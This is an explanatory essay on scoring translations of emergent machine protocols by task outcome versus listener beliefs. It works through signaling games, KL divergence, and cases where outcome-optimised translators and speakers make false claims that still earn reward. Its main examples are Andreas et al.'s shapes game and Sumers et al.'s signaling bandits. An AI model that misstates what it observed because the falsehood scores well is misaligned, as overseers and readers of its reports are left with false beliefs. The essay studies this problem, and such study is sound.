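# Translations that preserve task outcomes while misstating what messages mean

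## Two ways to score a translation of machine messages

Artificial agents that train together on a shared task often develop their own code for passing information to each other. Such a code is called a machine protocol, and the study of these codes is called emergent communication or emergent language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on the subject. To read a protocol, people use a translator, which is any procedure that replaces a message in one code with a message in another, usually a natural language such as English. One can score the translation by what a listener does after receiving it, or by what the listener then believes about the situation behind the original message. The two scores often agree, but a vague, false or invented sentence can still lead a listener to the right action.

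### Where the codes come from, and why no dictionary exists

The usual starting model is a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks an act. Both get the same payoff, and each state has exactly one right act.

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, describes how signals that initially mean nothing can acquire meaning through trial and error alone. The sender has one urn per state, filled with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has one urn per signal, filled with balls that stand for acts. Each player draws from the urn for the state or signal it has just observed. If the act is right, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew, which makes the same choice more likely next time. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this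 process provably ends in perfect coordination with probability one.

Neural networks can also develop a code without anyone specifying what the messages mean. A message may be a list of numbers, and the training algorithm adjusts speaker and listener together so that whatever numbers helped the pair earn reward become more likely. The task doesn't determine the meanings either. Swapping two signals in both players' strategies leaves every payoff unchanged, so an outsider who knows the game perfectly still doesn't know the code. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) measured how well people understood networks' messages in a game where the speaker described one of two images and the listener had to pick it. On hard pairs, the listener that had trained with the speaker was right 98% of the time, while people who read the same messages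 were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

Ordinary machine translation learns from parallel text, the same content in two languages. No such text exists for a machine protocol because there are no bilingual speakers. Pairing what agents and people say in the same situation does not guarantee that the two messages serve the same purpose, as Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) point out in *Translating Neuralese*, because one speaker may report its position where another announces a plan. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, applied methods that learn from unpaired text. They describe their work as the first attempt to translate such protocols without parallel data, although the 2017 work had already done so by using the game situations to link the two languages.

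Andreas and colleagues list three reasons in their slides for translating machine messages: to work with autonomous systems, to diagnose errors and to learn from the solutions the systems have found. Translation has become more pressing since agents built on large language models began to exchange internal vectors instead of text. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) presents one such system, which cut communication delay by up to 24 times. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, compared eighteen works of this kind and says the switch puts debugging, alignment auditing, safety review and interaction between people and AI at risk, because people cannot read the vectors. Some of these purposes only require people and machines to complete a task together. Others require people to form true beliefs about what the machine observed or computed, and the choice of score matters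 for these.

### One speaker, one listener

Take a single exchange. The speaker observes something, the speaker state $s$, and sends a message $m$. The listener receives $m$ and also has its own view of the situation, the context $c$. It takes an action $a$, and both players receive the reward $r(s, c, a)$. (This set-up and the belief distribution defined next follow Andreas and colleagues.)

Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, introduce such games with an example from the American Revolution. The sexton of Boston's North Church agreed with Paul Revere to hang one lantern in the steeple if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea. The army's route is the speaker state, the lanterns are the message, and Revere's warning to the countryside is the action.

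The belief distribution is the set of probabilities a listener assigns to the possible speaker states after receiving the message. Bayes' rule gives it:

$$p(s \mid m, c) = \frac{p(m \mid s)\, p(s, c)}{\sum_{s'} p(m \mid s')\, p(s', c)}$$

For each state the speaker might have been in, the formula multiplies how common that state is in this context by how often the speaker sends $m$ in it, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Because the definition uses only the speaker's habits and the frequency of each state, it doesn't require the listener to have a mind, and it works as well for a list of numbers as for a word.

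The action distribution, $p(a \mid m, c)$, gives the probability of each action the listener might take after the message. The distinction between the two distributions predates any attempt to translate machine protocols. Skyrms measures the information a signal carries about the state separately from the information it carries about the act. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, gives both formulas, which differ only in whether they sum over states or acts.

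An outcome score is based on the listener's action distribution. Researchers give the listener the translation in place of the original message, let it act, and average the reward. They may report the result as reward, accuracy or the share of tasks completed. A stricter variant compares the action distribution the translation produces with the one the original message produced, but it also measures only actions.

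A belief score compares the belief distribution that the original message supports, given how the trained agents use it, with the one that the translation produces under the listener's convention. That convention is the set of meanings the listener attached to words before it could adapt to the translator. The comparison has to average over the contexts in which the message occurs, since a phrase can match the message well in one context and mislead in another.

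The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $P$ for the beliefs the original message supports and $Q$ for those the translation produces, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{s} P(s) \log_2 \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different, so a lower divergence means a better belief score. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is measured in bits.

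Suppose the sexton is almost always right, so that one lantern implies a probability of 0.99 for land and 0.01 for sea. Someone translates the lantern for a farmer who doesn't know the code and must choose which of two roads to guard, with equal stakes for each.

| Translation | Farmer's probability for land | Divergence (bits) | Road the farmer guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They are coming by land" | 0.99 | 0 | inland |
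| "By land, possibly" | 0.60 | 0.66 | inland |
| "They are coming" | 0.50 | 0.92 | either |
| "They are coming by sea" | 0.01 | 6.50 | coastal |

The third row, for instance, is 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.5), or 0.976 − 0.056. The measure is not symmetric. If the original message had supported even odds and the translator had rendered it as "by land", the divergence would be 2.33 bits, against 0.92 for the opposite mistake. Adding unsupported certainty therefore increases the divergence more than losing detail does, and the divergence is infinite if the translation gives zero probability to a state the message left open.

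Counting how much information a translation carries is not an adequate way to score it. A translator that always swaps land and sea passes on every bit of information the lanterns carried, even though every one of its sentences is false by the farmer's convention.

### Why the right action proves so little

A sensible listener takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs:

$$a^*(m, c) = \arg\max_a \sum_s p(s \mid m, c)\, r(s, c, a)$$

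The farmer guards the inland road whenever the probability of land is above one half. The translation "By land, possibly" therefore loses two thirds of a bit without worsening the outcome. Many belief distributions lead to the same action, so a score computed from the action alone is the same for all of them. But if the translation reproduces the original beliefs exactly, this listener does exactly as well as with the original message.

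In the two-road game, a false translation shows up in the outcome score because each state calls for a different action. When several states share an action, a falsehood can go undetected. Suppose the sexton also sees whether the column is infantry or artillery, and the farmer's best move is the same for both. With four equally likely states, identifying the state takes two bits, but choosing the right road takes only one. Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy communication, to make the general point that the payoffs and the frequencies of the states determine how much information about the state must reach the action for a given level of success. A translator can drop or reverse anything in the message beyond that minimum without lowering the outcome score. For example, "artillery, by land" scores the same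 as "infantry, by land", whichever is true.

Agents can also succeed at a task while misunderstanding each other when there is no translator between them. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents played a Lewis game with two states and two acts. The sender never saw the act, the receiver never saw the state, and neither knew which act suited which state. After 10,000 episodes, the pairs earned the maximum reward. Yet in about half the episodes, the sender would have picked the other act if it had received its own signal. In around 40% of the 1,000 runs, the two agents had settled on opposite codes. Each used the signals one way when sending and the reverse way when receiving, and the reversals cancelled out.

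After a third agent joined, average reward got no higher than 80% of the maximum, even after another 10,000 episodes. Trios in which every agent had trained with every other almost always agreed on the signals, because with only two possible codes, three agents cannot each use the opposite code from both others. The game is tiny and rather extreme (the agents share no observations except the signal and the reward), and it measures agreement in usage, not belief distributions. Still, it is a direct counterexample to the assumption that steady success shows agents interpret the signals the same way.

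### Four ways to keep the action and misstate the message

Suppose the accurate translation of a message is "the left burner is on low", and the listener should keep their hands off the stove.

A coarse translation is true but omits distinctions the original made. "Part of the stove is hot," for example, omits which burner and how high. Some coarseness is hard to avoid when the original is a large vector. Liu puts the raw capacity of one internal vector of a language model at over 40,000 bits, compared with 15 to 17 bits for a single word-like token. Not all of that capacity holds content anyone uses, so the real loss is surely smaller than those figures suggest, but a short sentence will usually leave something out. Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wanted to know.

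"The stove is broken" is a false translation because, by the listener's convention, it is untrue of the speaker state. It stops people from touching the stove just as well as a true translation would, perhaps better. But a belief score penalises it heavily, as in the last row of the farmer's table.

A translator can also add content that the message lacked, as in "the left burner is on low because Anna is making soup". The part about the burner is accurate, but the translator invented the part about the soup, even though it may be true. Both scores can miss this kind of addition. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as a speaker state. If the list of states covers only burners, the soup changes neither the action nor the measured beliefs. If the list also includes who is cooking and why, the penalty for unsupported certainty applies.

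Finally, suppose a housemate is told "it looks like rain" whenever a burner is on, and has learned the connection. The sentence is a private code, wording that one trained listener can use although its ordinary meaning is false or irrelevant. The ordinary meaning can also be true but useless. In one of the image games of Lazaridou and colleagues, the speaker's sentence was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener that had trained with the speaker picked the right one, but a person could only guess. They call this pragmatic drift, a gap between the interpretation the speaker relies on and the one a human would give. The belief score for a private code depends on whose interpretation is used to calculate it. The score shows no error when the beliefs are based on the trained listener's habits, and shows the misstatement only when they come from someone who takes the words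 in their ordinary sense.

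## A false word that makes the listener pull the right lever

Andreas and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two scores with a game small enough to solve by hand. It has three shapes: a square, a hexagon and a circle. One language has a separate name for each shape. The other has only two words, "few" for shapes with few sides and "many" for shapes with many sides, including both the hexagon and the circle. The speaker secretly receives one of the shapes and sends a word. The listener then pulls a lever marked "large" or "small", and wins if the lever matches the shape's size. The 2017 paper shows the sizes only in a drawing, but *Learning from Language* (Andreas, 2018) states them: the circle is small and the other two shapes are large.

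Two players who share the three-word language can win every round, but with the two-word language they can win at most two rounds in three, because "many" covers one large shape and one small one. Suppose the speaker uses the three-word language, the listener understands only "few" and "many", and a translator stands between them. "Square" is easy to translate because "few" fits it exactly, but "hexagon" is difficult.

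### The arithmetic

Assume each shape comes up a third of the time. A listener who hears "few" is certain of the square. A listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon and the circle a probability of one half each. The original word "hexagon" supports certainty about the hexagon, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduces to $\log_2 (1/Q(\text{hexagon}))$. For "many", $Q(\text{hexagon})$ is one half, so the divergence is 1 bit (ln 2, or about 0.69 nats). For "few", $Q(\text{hexagon})$ is zero, so the divergence is infinite.

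A translator that matches beliefs therefore renders "hexagon" as "many", which is true but coarse, while one that matches actions renders it as "few", because only "few" guarantees that the listener will pull "large". Andreas and colleagues put the word "lie" in quotation marks when describing this choice, and say it produces "a maximally inaccurate listener belief".

| | Belief-matching translator | Action-matching translator |
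|---|---|---|
| Word for the square | few | few |
| Word for the hexagon | many | few |
| Word for the circle | many | many |
| Correct levers, if the listener pulls "small" on "many" | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Divergence for "hexagon" | 1 bit | infinite |
| Average divergence over the three shapes | 2/3 bit | infinite |
| Average probability the listener gives to the true shape | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The infinite values come from assuming that nobody ever misuses a word. If the listener thinks speakers pick the wrong word one time in a hundred, the hexagon still has a probability of 1 in 101 after "few". The divergence is then 6.7 bits for "few" and 1.01 for "many", so the ranking does not change.

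The perfect lever score also depends on an assumption. A listener who hears "many" has no reason to prefer either lever, since the hexagon and the circle are equally likely. If the listener always pulls "small", the action-matching translator gets every round right. If the listener tosses a coin, it gets five rounds in six. And if the listener always pulls "large", the circle always goes wrong and the score falls to two thirds, the same as for belief matching, which scores two thirds in all of these cases. In that last case there is also nothing to gain from the false word, because a truthful "many" would already have led the listener to pull "large" for the hexagon. The false word pays only when the true one might lead to the wrong action. (Making circles slightly more common than hexagons removes the tie, and a rational listener then always pulls "small" on "many".)

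The last row of the table is also the accuracy of a listener who guesses the shape in proportion to its beliefs, which is two thirds with the belief-matching translator and one half with the action-matching one. But a listener who always guesses the circle after "many" would be right two thirds of the time with either translator. So even testing the listener directly on the shape can miss the false word if the test records only the listener's best guess and not the probability it gives each shape.

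The two-word language has enough capacity for the whole task, since either translator's output carries 0.92 bits about the shape and conveying the shape's size also takes 0.92 bits. But used truthfully, the words separate the square from the other two shapes, while the levers require separating the circle from the other two. The action-matching translator keeps the same words but groups the hexagon with the square. Of the eight ways to assign "few" and "many" to the three shapes, only one is true for every shape, and only one gets every lever right with a listener who pulls "small" on "many". These two assignments differ only in the word for the hexagon.

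Someone translating into English could say "a large hexagon" and satisfy both scores. The conflict in this example comes from a poor vocabulary, so it tells us less about translation into a full natural language. This limitation is probably smaller than it seems, because the translator that Andreas and colleagues built picks from a fixed inventory of words and phrases that people used while playing, which may well lack a phrase that is both true and useful. Even when such a phrase exists, an outcome score may not favour it, as in the stove example. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted users to understand the systems as well as work with them. They also proved a limit on how much reward a rational listener can lose as a result.

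### If meaning is use, is "few" still false?

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Someone who takes this view can object that the action-matching translator's word is not false. The translator uses "few" for both squares and hexagons, and a listener who plays long enough can learn this usage. For that listener, "few" has come to mean "large", which correctly describes a hexagon.

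The calculation supports the objection. A listener who knows the translator's habits assigns probability one half each to the square and the hexagon after "few", and is certain of the circle after "many". The divergence is 1 bit each for the square and the hexagon and zero for the circle. The average is two thirds of a bit, the same as for the belief-matching translator with a listener who follows the ordinary convention. The average probability of the true shape is also two thirds in both cases. The adapted listener always pulls the right lever, without any assumption about ties. For this listener, the action-matching translator is as good on beliefs as the belief-matching one and better on outcomes.

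Whether the listener ever learns the translator's real usage depends on the feedback it gets. Suppose it is told only whether each pull was right. After "few" it pulls "large" and is always right, so nothing contradicts its belief that the shape was a square. The other rounds contain a clue, because after "many" the "small" lever works every time, when by the ordinary convention it should work half the time. But the listener can explain this by supposing that hexagons never come up and that squares are twice as common as circles. That hypothesis fits every word and reward the listener will ever observe, and under it "few" still means a square. To discover the real usage, the listener has to see some of the shapes or know in advance that hexagons occur.

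If the listener does see the shapes and adapts, "few" becomes a private code, but someone who never played and reads a log of the translated messages will still take every hexagon for a square. Andreas and colleagues wanted translations to serve such readers, "human users without prior exposure to a learned model", who need to predict what the model will do and diagnose its errors. The objection is right that a word is false only relative to some convention, but the convention that matters need not be the one the listener inside the game uses.

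If the reader had a glossary in which "few" means "large", the message and the glossary together would be a true but coarse translation. I think this is the best version of the "meaning is use" position.

But whoever writes the glossary must first work out how the translator uses words. When the translator learned that usage in training, this is the original decoding problem again, with the translator's English in place of the machine protocol.

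When the task changes, the false word lowers the accuracy of a reader who keeps to the ordinary convention. The table gives the share of correct answers, again assuming that the listener pulls the "small" lever when it hears "many" and guesses shapes in proportion to its beliefs.

| Task | Belief-matching translator | Action-matching translator |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever for the shape's size | 2/3 | 1 |
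| Pull a lever for few or many sides | 1 | 2/3 |
| Name the shape | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The action-matching translator does better than the belief-matching one in the size game and worse in the sides game, by the same margin. If the two games were equally common, the translators would tie at five sixths, and adding the naming game would put the belief-matching translator ahead. Adapting to the action-matching translator helps the listener only partly. A listener who has learned that "few" means "large" names the shape correctly two thirds of the time, but is still right only two thirds of the time in the sides game, because the translator no longer distinguishes a square from a hexagon.

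### A game that separates truth from usefulness

The translator in the shapes game had no word for the hexagon that was both true and useful. Human speakers can usually choose among many true and false statements, so their choices can show how much weight they give to truth and to usefulness. Lewis's signaling game can't be used to measure this, because a listener who knows the state also knows the right act. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated three speakers in a game of that kind. One aimed at accurate beliefs, one at getting the listener to take the best action, and one at the highest expected reward, but all three behaved identically.

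They therefore designed a game called signaling bandits. (In machine learning, a bandit is a problem in which a player chooses among options with unknown payoffs.) The game has nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while the shapes are worth 1, 0 and −1, with the circle at 1. An object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values, so a green circle is worth 3. The speaker knows these values and the listener doesn't. In each round, the listener chooses from three of the nine objects, and the speaker makes one claim about the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2".

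The simulated listener takes the claim literally and then picks an object with probability

$$\pi_L(a \mid u, A) \propto \exp\{\beta_L R_L(a, u)\}$$

where $A$ is the set on offer, $R_L(a,u)$ is the reward the listener expects from object $a$ after the claim $u$, and $\beta_L$ controls how reliably the listener picks whatever looks best.

This formula shows why exaggeration can help. Suppose the best of three objects is the only circle, and the listener expects features it hasn't heard about to be worth zero on average. With $\beta_L = 3$, the value in the simulations, the true claim "circles are worth 1" leads the listener to pick the circle 91% of the time. The false claim "circles are worth 2" raises this to 99.5%. A listener who always took the best-looking object would pick the circle either way, so exaggeration helps here only because the listener's choices are noisy. The false belief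 can do harm later. If the listener then learns that green is worth 2, it will rate a red circle as highly as a green object whose shape is worth zero, although the red circle is worth half as much.

The belief speaker tries to maximise $\log P_L(w \mid u)$, the log probability that the listener assigns to the true values $w$. The action speaker tries to maximise $\log \pi_L(a^* \mid u, A)$, where $a^*$ is the best object on offer. The reward speaker, which Sumers and colleagues call the combined speaker, tries to maximise the listener's expected reward, $\sum_a \pi_L(a \mid u, A)\,R(a, w)$. The table averages results over all 84 possible sets of three objects. The last column gives the reward when the listener uses the same belief to choose from other sets.

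| Speaker | True claims | Listener picks the best object | Points in this set | Points across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The action and reward speakers, which were both designed around outcomes, earned their listeners more than twice as many points as the belief speaker, and about two thirds of their claims were false. Those claims did some harm in other sets, but it looks small partly because the belief speaker chose among true claims at random and spent many rounds on facts as useless as "red is worth 0". When Sumers and colleagues had every speaker always send its best message, the action and reward speakers still made false claims slightly more than half the time, but they beat the belief speaker in other sets too, with 0.69 and 0.71 points against 0.54. The simulations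 show that true claims help the listener little when they are irrelevant, but not that false claims do more harm than good.

In a wider decision problem, the reward speaker was truthful if it always sent its best message. Sumers and colleagues had the speakers choose a single message with all nine objects on offer, then tested the listener on sets of three. The reward speaker made only the true claim "green is worth 2", which helps whenever a green object is available, as in 64 of the 84 sets. It earned an average of 1.28 points. The action speaker chose messages only to steer the listener to the green circle, so it was indifferent between that claim and the false "circles are worth 2", and it averaged 0.96 points. Widening the problem was therefore not enough to make a speaker truthful unless the speaker also took into account how good each of the listener's possible choices would be. Even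 then, with noisier speakers, only 53% of the reward speaker's claims were true.

All of this assumes that listeners take every claim at face value. A listener who expected exaggeration could discount it, which would be the same adaptation described in the "meaning is use" objection.

### How people make the trade

In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues put people in the speaker's position. They address an old dispute about two of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which tell speakers to be truthful and to be relevant. They trace the dispute to a split between theories that define a speaker's goal by the listener's beliefs and those that define it by the listener's actions, and they propose a model that includes both goals.

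The cover story was foraging for mushrooms. A mushroom has a colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and a texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). Speakers can assign any of five values to any of the six features, which makes 30 possible claims. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, part of a code library that formalises theories of language, sets out the model's equations and the fitted values. Truthfulness is

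$$U_T(u \mid w) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } u \text{ is true} \\ -1 & \text{if } u \text{ is false} \end{cases}$$

Relevance, $U_R$, measures how well the listener chooses among the available mushrooms $A$ after hearing the claim. The speaker weighs the two against each other, minus a cost $C(u)$ for making the claim:

$$U_C(u \mid w, A) = \lambda\, U_R(u \mid w, A) + (1 - \lambda)\, U_T(u \mid w) - C(u)$$

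Only truth counts at $\lambda = 0$, and only relevance counts at $\lambda = 1$. In this game, a message can have one without the other. "Green is +2" is true but irrelevant if no green mushrooms are on offer. "Spots are +2" is false, since spots are worth +1, but it can lead the listener to choose the best mushroom.

In the first experiment, participants chose freely from the 30 claims. In the second, they decided whether to endorse specific claims. Each experiment pushed some participants toward truth, some toward relevance, and others toward neither. The table shows the value of $\lambda$ that best fits each group.

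| Participants | Free choice of claim | Endorsing a given claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed toward truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Left alone | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Pushed toward relevance | 0.85 | 0.90 |

No group pursued only accurate beliefs or only good actions. Sumers and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that people pursue both together, and from the second that when the two conflict, people make gradual trade-offs between them instead of giving either strict priority.

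The weights are easier to interpret as the gain in the listener's result needed to offset a false claim. Replacing a true claim with a false one lowers the truth term by $2(1-\lambda)$, so the false claim breaks even when it improves the listener's result by $2(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. If relevance is counted in mushroom points, as in the 2021 simulations, the break-even gain for participants whom the experimenters did not steer was about 1.6 points in the free-choice experiment and 0.7 points in the endorsement experiment. For participants steered toward truth, it was 3.7 and 11.3 points. Mushrooms range from −3 to 3, so no claim can improve the listener's result by more than 6 points. On this model, participants steered toward truth in the endorsement experiment would therefore never favour a false claim over a true one that was equally easy to produce.

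The gap between 1.6 and 0.7 suggests that people don't always give truth the same weight relative to usefulness. They may hold their own statements to a higher standard than statements they only approve, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. The truth term is also much cruder than a belief score. It counts both "spots are +2" and "spots are −2" as −1, though the first is a mild exaggeration and the second would turn the listener against a good mushroom. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts* (2024) later used the same game to measure how language models trade honesty against helpfulness.

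The formula also applies to the hexagon. Suppose a correct lever is worth one point and the listener pulls "small" on hearing "many". Calling the hexagon "few" then has a value of $\lambda - (1-\lambda)$, and calling it "many" has a value of $1-\lambda$, so "few" wins when $\lambda$ is above two thirds. The two estimates for participants left alone fall on either side of that threshold. Someone with a weight of 0.55 would favour "many", and someone with 0.75 would favour "few". A translator trained only on the listener's reward has a weight of 1 and always chooses "few". Adding a fixed bonus for truth moves the threshold but doesn't guarantee the true word at every stake. If a correct lever were worth ten points, "few" would win for any weight above one sixth.

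## A detailed report shortened to an instruction

A translator can also discard most of a message without saying anything false. Suppose a self-driving car is in or near an intersection that another driver wants to cross. The map is a four-by-four grid with cells numbered 1 to 16, row by row from the north-west corner, and the middle four cells (6, 7, 10 and 11) form the intersection. The car is equally likely to be in any cell, and it sends its exact cell in a machine protocol. The translator has only two English words, and it says "wait" if the car is in the intersection and "go" if it isn't. The other driver should cross only when the intersection is empty, so following the translation always leads to the right action.

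The original message carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. The translator says "wait" a quarter of the time and "go" the rest of the time, so its output carries

$$-\tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac14 - \tfrac34 \log_2 \tfrac34 = 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

The missing 3.19 bits are also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs. The divergence is 2 bits after "wait", which leaves four cells open, and 3.58 bits after "go", which leaves twelve. Both are finite, unlike the divergence for the false word in the shapes game. A driver guessing the cell would be right 1 time in 4 after "wait" and 1 time in 12 after "go", or 1 time in 8 overall.

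None of this matters for crossing the road, but it matters when the listener has a different job. If the car breaks down, the listener might have to send a tow truck to the right cell. Or a road crew might need to know whether the car is in the northern half of the map. Two of the four intersection cells are there, and so are six of the other twelve, so the odds are even whichever word the crew hears. The table gives the share of correct answers.

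| Listener's task | Original message | "Wait" or "go" | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross only if the intersection is empty | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Say whether the car is in the northern half | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Send a tow truck to the car's cell | 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The translation helps the road crew no more than receiving no message would. A translation that served both the driver and the crew would need four messages and would carry 1.81 bits. Serving the tow truck would require all 4 bits. A translation that served every possible task as well as the original would have to give listeners the same beliefs as the original does.

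### Why a recommendation is enough for any one task

The crossing illustrates a general result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that if a sender can achieve an expected payoff with some system of messages, the sender can also achieve it with messages that only recommend actions. They call such a system straightforward if the listener always follows the recommendation.

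The proof works by relabelling. Take all the messages that lead the listener to choose action $a$, and replace them with the single message "do $a$". After each original message $m$, action $a$ was at least as good as any alternative $a'$:

$$\sum_s p(s \mid m)\, r(s, a) \;\ge\; \sum_s p(s \mid m)\, r(s, a')$$

Multiplying each inequality by the probability of its message and adding the results gives the same inequality for a listener who knows only that the sender would have chosen one of those messages, so that listener still picks $a$. Each action occurs in the same states with the same probabilities as before, so every payoff is unchanged. In the car example, cells 6, 7, 10 and 11 become "wait" and the other twelve become "go".

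The result requires a listener who updates by Bayes' rule, starts from the same probabilities as the sender and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If two actions tie, the listener picks the one the sender prefers. The listener also knows the sender's rule for choosing messages, and the sender must follow it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a school's coarse grading policy as an example of this commitment. Because the listener knows the rule, messages in this setting can be coarse but not false.

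The most important assumption here is that payoffs depend only on the state and the action, not on what the listener believes. An outcome score meets this condition by construction, so it can never rate a full report above the best set of recommendations. But training on outcomes won't necessarily turn reports into instructions, because the two get the same score. Something else has to favor instructions, such as a small vocabulary or a penalty on length.

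The sender and the listener may want different things. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor designs an investigation to get as many convictions as possible, and the judge knows this. Although only 30% of defendants are guilty, the best design for the prosecutor leads a rational judge to convict 60% of them. A translator designed to make the other driver wait as often as possible could similarly say "wait" for the four intersection cells and four of the others. If waiting needlessly and crossing wrongly are equally bad, a driver who hears "wait" may as well obey, because waiting and going are equally likely to be right. The driver then makes the right choice three quarters of the time, no more often than someone who ignores the translator and always goes. An outcome score based on the driver's reward would reveal the problem, since a driver with a truthful translator gets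 every crossing right.

A translator often doesn't know enough about its listener to recommend a single action. Suppose some of the other drivers have long trucks, which also can't cross when the car is in either of two cells next to the intersection. If the translator says "go" for those two cells, a truck driver who hears "go" has a 1 in 6 chance of meeting the car. If it says "wait", drivers of ordinary cars stop unnecessarily 1 time in 8. Kamenica and Gentzkow say their result still holds when the listener has private information. But the recommendation then has to be a plan that covers the possibilities, such as "go unless you are driving a truck". With that third message, the translation carries 1.30 bits instead of 0.81.

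They also note that the result does not extend easily to several listeners who receive private messages and care about one another's actions. Two drivers on crossing roads who each hear "go" would want to know what the other heard. Timing can also cause trouble, because a driver told to wait has to decide when to stop waiting. If the connection drops after one message, a driver who knew the car's cell could estimate when it would clear the intersection, while a driver who heard only "wait" would have much less information to use.

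### Report or instruction?

"Wait" might be an instruction rather than a coarse report. When a signal always goes with one state and one act, it could mean "the state is X" or "do Y". David Lewis noticed this ambiguity in *Convention* (1969), and Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes the signals in Lewis's games as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives. This matters for scoring translations because a belief score treats every message as evidence about the state.

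Lewis separated the two readings by who has to deliberate. Huttegger (2007) explains in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* that a signal is indicative if only the receiver has to deliberate, imperative if only the sender does, and neutral if both descriptions fit. By this test, the car's original message is indicative, because the car transmits its position and the driver has to work out whether cell 7 lies in the intersection. "Wait" is imperative because the translator has already worked that out. So the translator changed the type of message as well as the amount of detail.

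Huttegger built a game in which each player chooses whether to deliberate. In one state, the players earn the payoff only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once, and in the other they must swap roles. In simulations of evolving populations, every run ended with the right act and the right deliberator in both states. In a second version, the players still earned half the payoff if they chose the right act but the wrong one of them deliberated. About 80% of runs then reached the ideal arrangement, and in the rest one player always deliberated and the other never did. In the junction example, the model implies that the right kind of message depends on urgency. A driver about to enter the intersection needs "wait", while one still a minute away could use the cell to plan.

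*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) reports two objections to this approach. Franke objects that linguists don't decide whether a sentence is a command by checking whether the speaker deliberated. Kevin Zollman (2011) objects that in Huttegger's best equilibria each signal carries perfect information about both the state and the act. On Zollman's criterion, an indicative carries perfect information only about the state, and an imperative only about the act.

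Zollman gets this asymmetry from a game with one sender and two receivers, who must perform different acts. The state determines which receiver performs which act. The sender can send both receivers the same signal, which each interprets in its own way. That signal reveals the state but doesn't correspond to a single act. Alternatively, the sender can send them different signals, which both interpret by the same rule. Each signal then determines an act, but someone who doesn't know which receiver got it can't tell what the state is.

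"Wait" is an imperative on this criterion because it fixes what the driver does but is compatible with four cells. The original message is harder to classify. It fixes the cell, but if the driver is the only listener, it also fixes the act, because that driver always waits in response to cell 7. It becomes indicative once the tow-truck dispatcher also listens, because the two listeners then act differently on the same message. This seems right, because much of what makes a message a report is that people can use it for purposes the sender didn't plan for, and the translation into "wait" and "go" removed that possibility. But the classification also depends on how finely the states are divided. If the only states are "intersection occupied" and "intersection empty", then "wait" carries perfect information about both state and act, and no longer counts as an imperative.

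Skyrms, in *Signals*, avoids the choice by allowing a signal to have both kinds of content. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, explain this informational content as a list with one entry for each state, which measures how much the signal changes that state's probability:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid m)}{P(s)}$$

For "wait", the entry is 2 for each of the four intersection cells and minus infinity for the other twelve, so the list amounts to the proposition that the car is in the intersection. The matching list for acts has 2 for waiting and minus infinity for going. On average, the translator's words carry 0.81 bits about the cell and 0.81 bits about the act, while the car's own message carries 4 bits about the cell and the same 0.81 about the act. On this view, a report and an instruction differ in degree, and the instruction contains only as much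 information about the state as is needed to determine the act.

A weakness of informational content is that it rarely allows a signal to be false. Suppose the translator malfunctions and says "go" in 1 of every 100 cases where the car is in the intersection. "Go" then no longer rules out that the car is in the intersection, but only makes it unlikely (about 1 in 300), so a "go" that causes a crash is not false by this measure. Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* argues that Skyrms's account cannot accommodate misrepresentation, and proposes that a signal's content is what it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which different states get different signals. On this proposal, if the only states are "occupied" and "empty", "go" means that the intersection is empty, and the "go" before the crash is false.

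Shea and colleagues instead add a second kind of content, which they call functional content. A signal has it only if some selection process maintains the equilibrium in which the signal is used, and the receiver responds differently to that signal than to at least one other. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, they compare each player's payoff with a baseline, the average payoff when the receiver ignores all signals and always takes the best single act. They exclude states in which either player fails to beat the baseline. They weight each remaining state by its probability given the signal and by the size of the gain, using the smaller gain if the players' gains differ.

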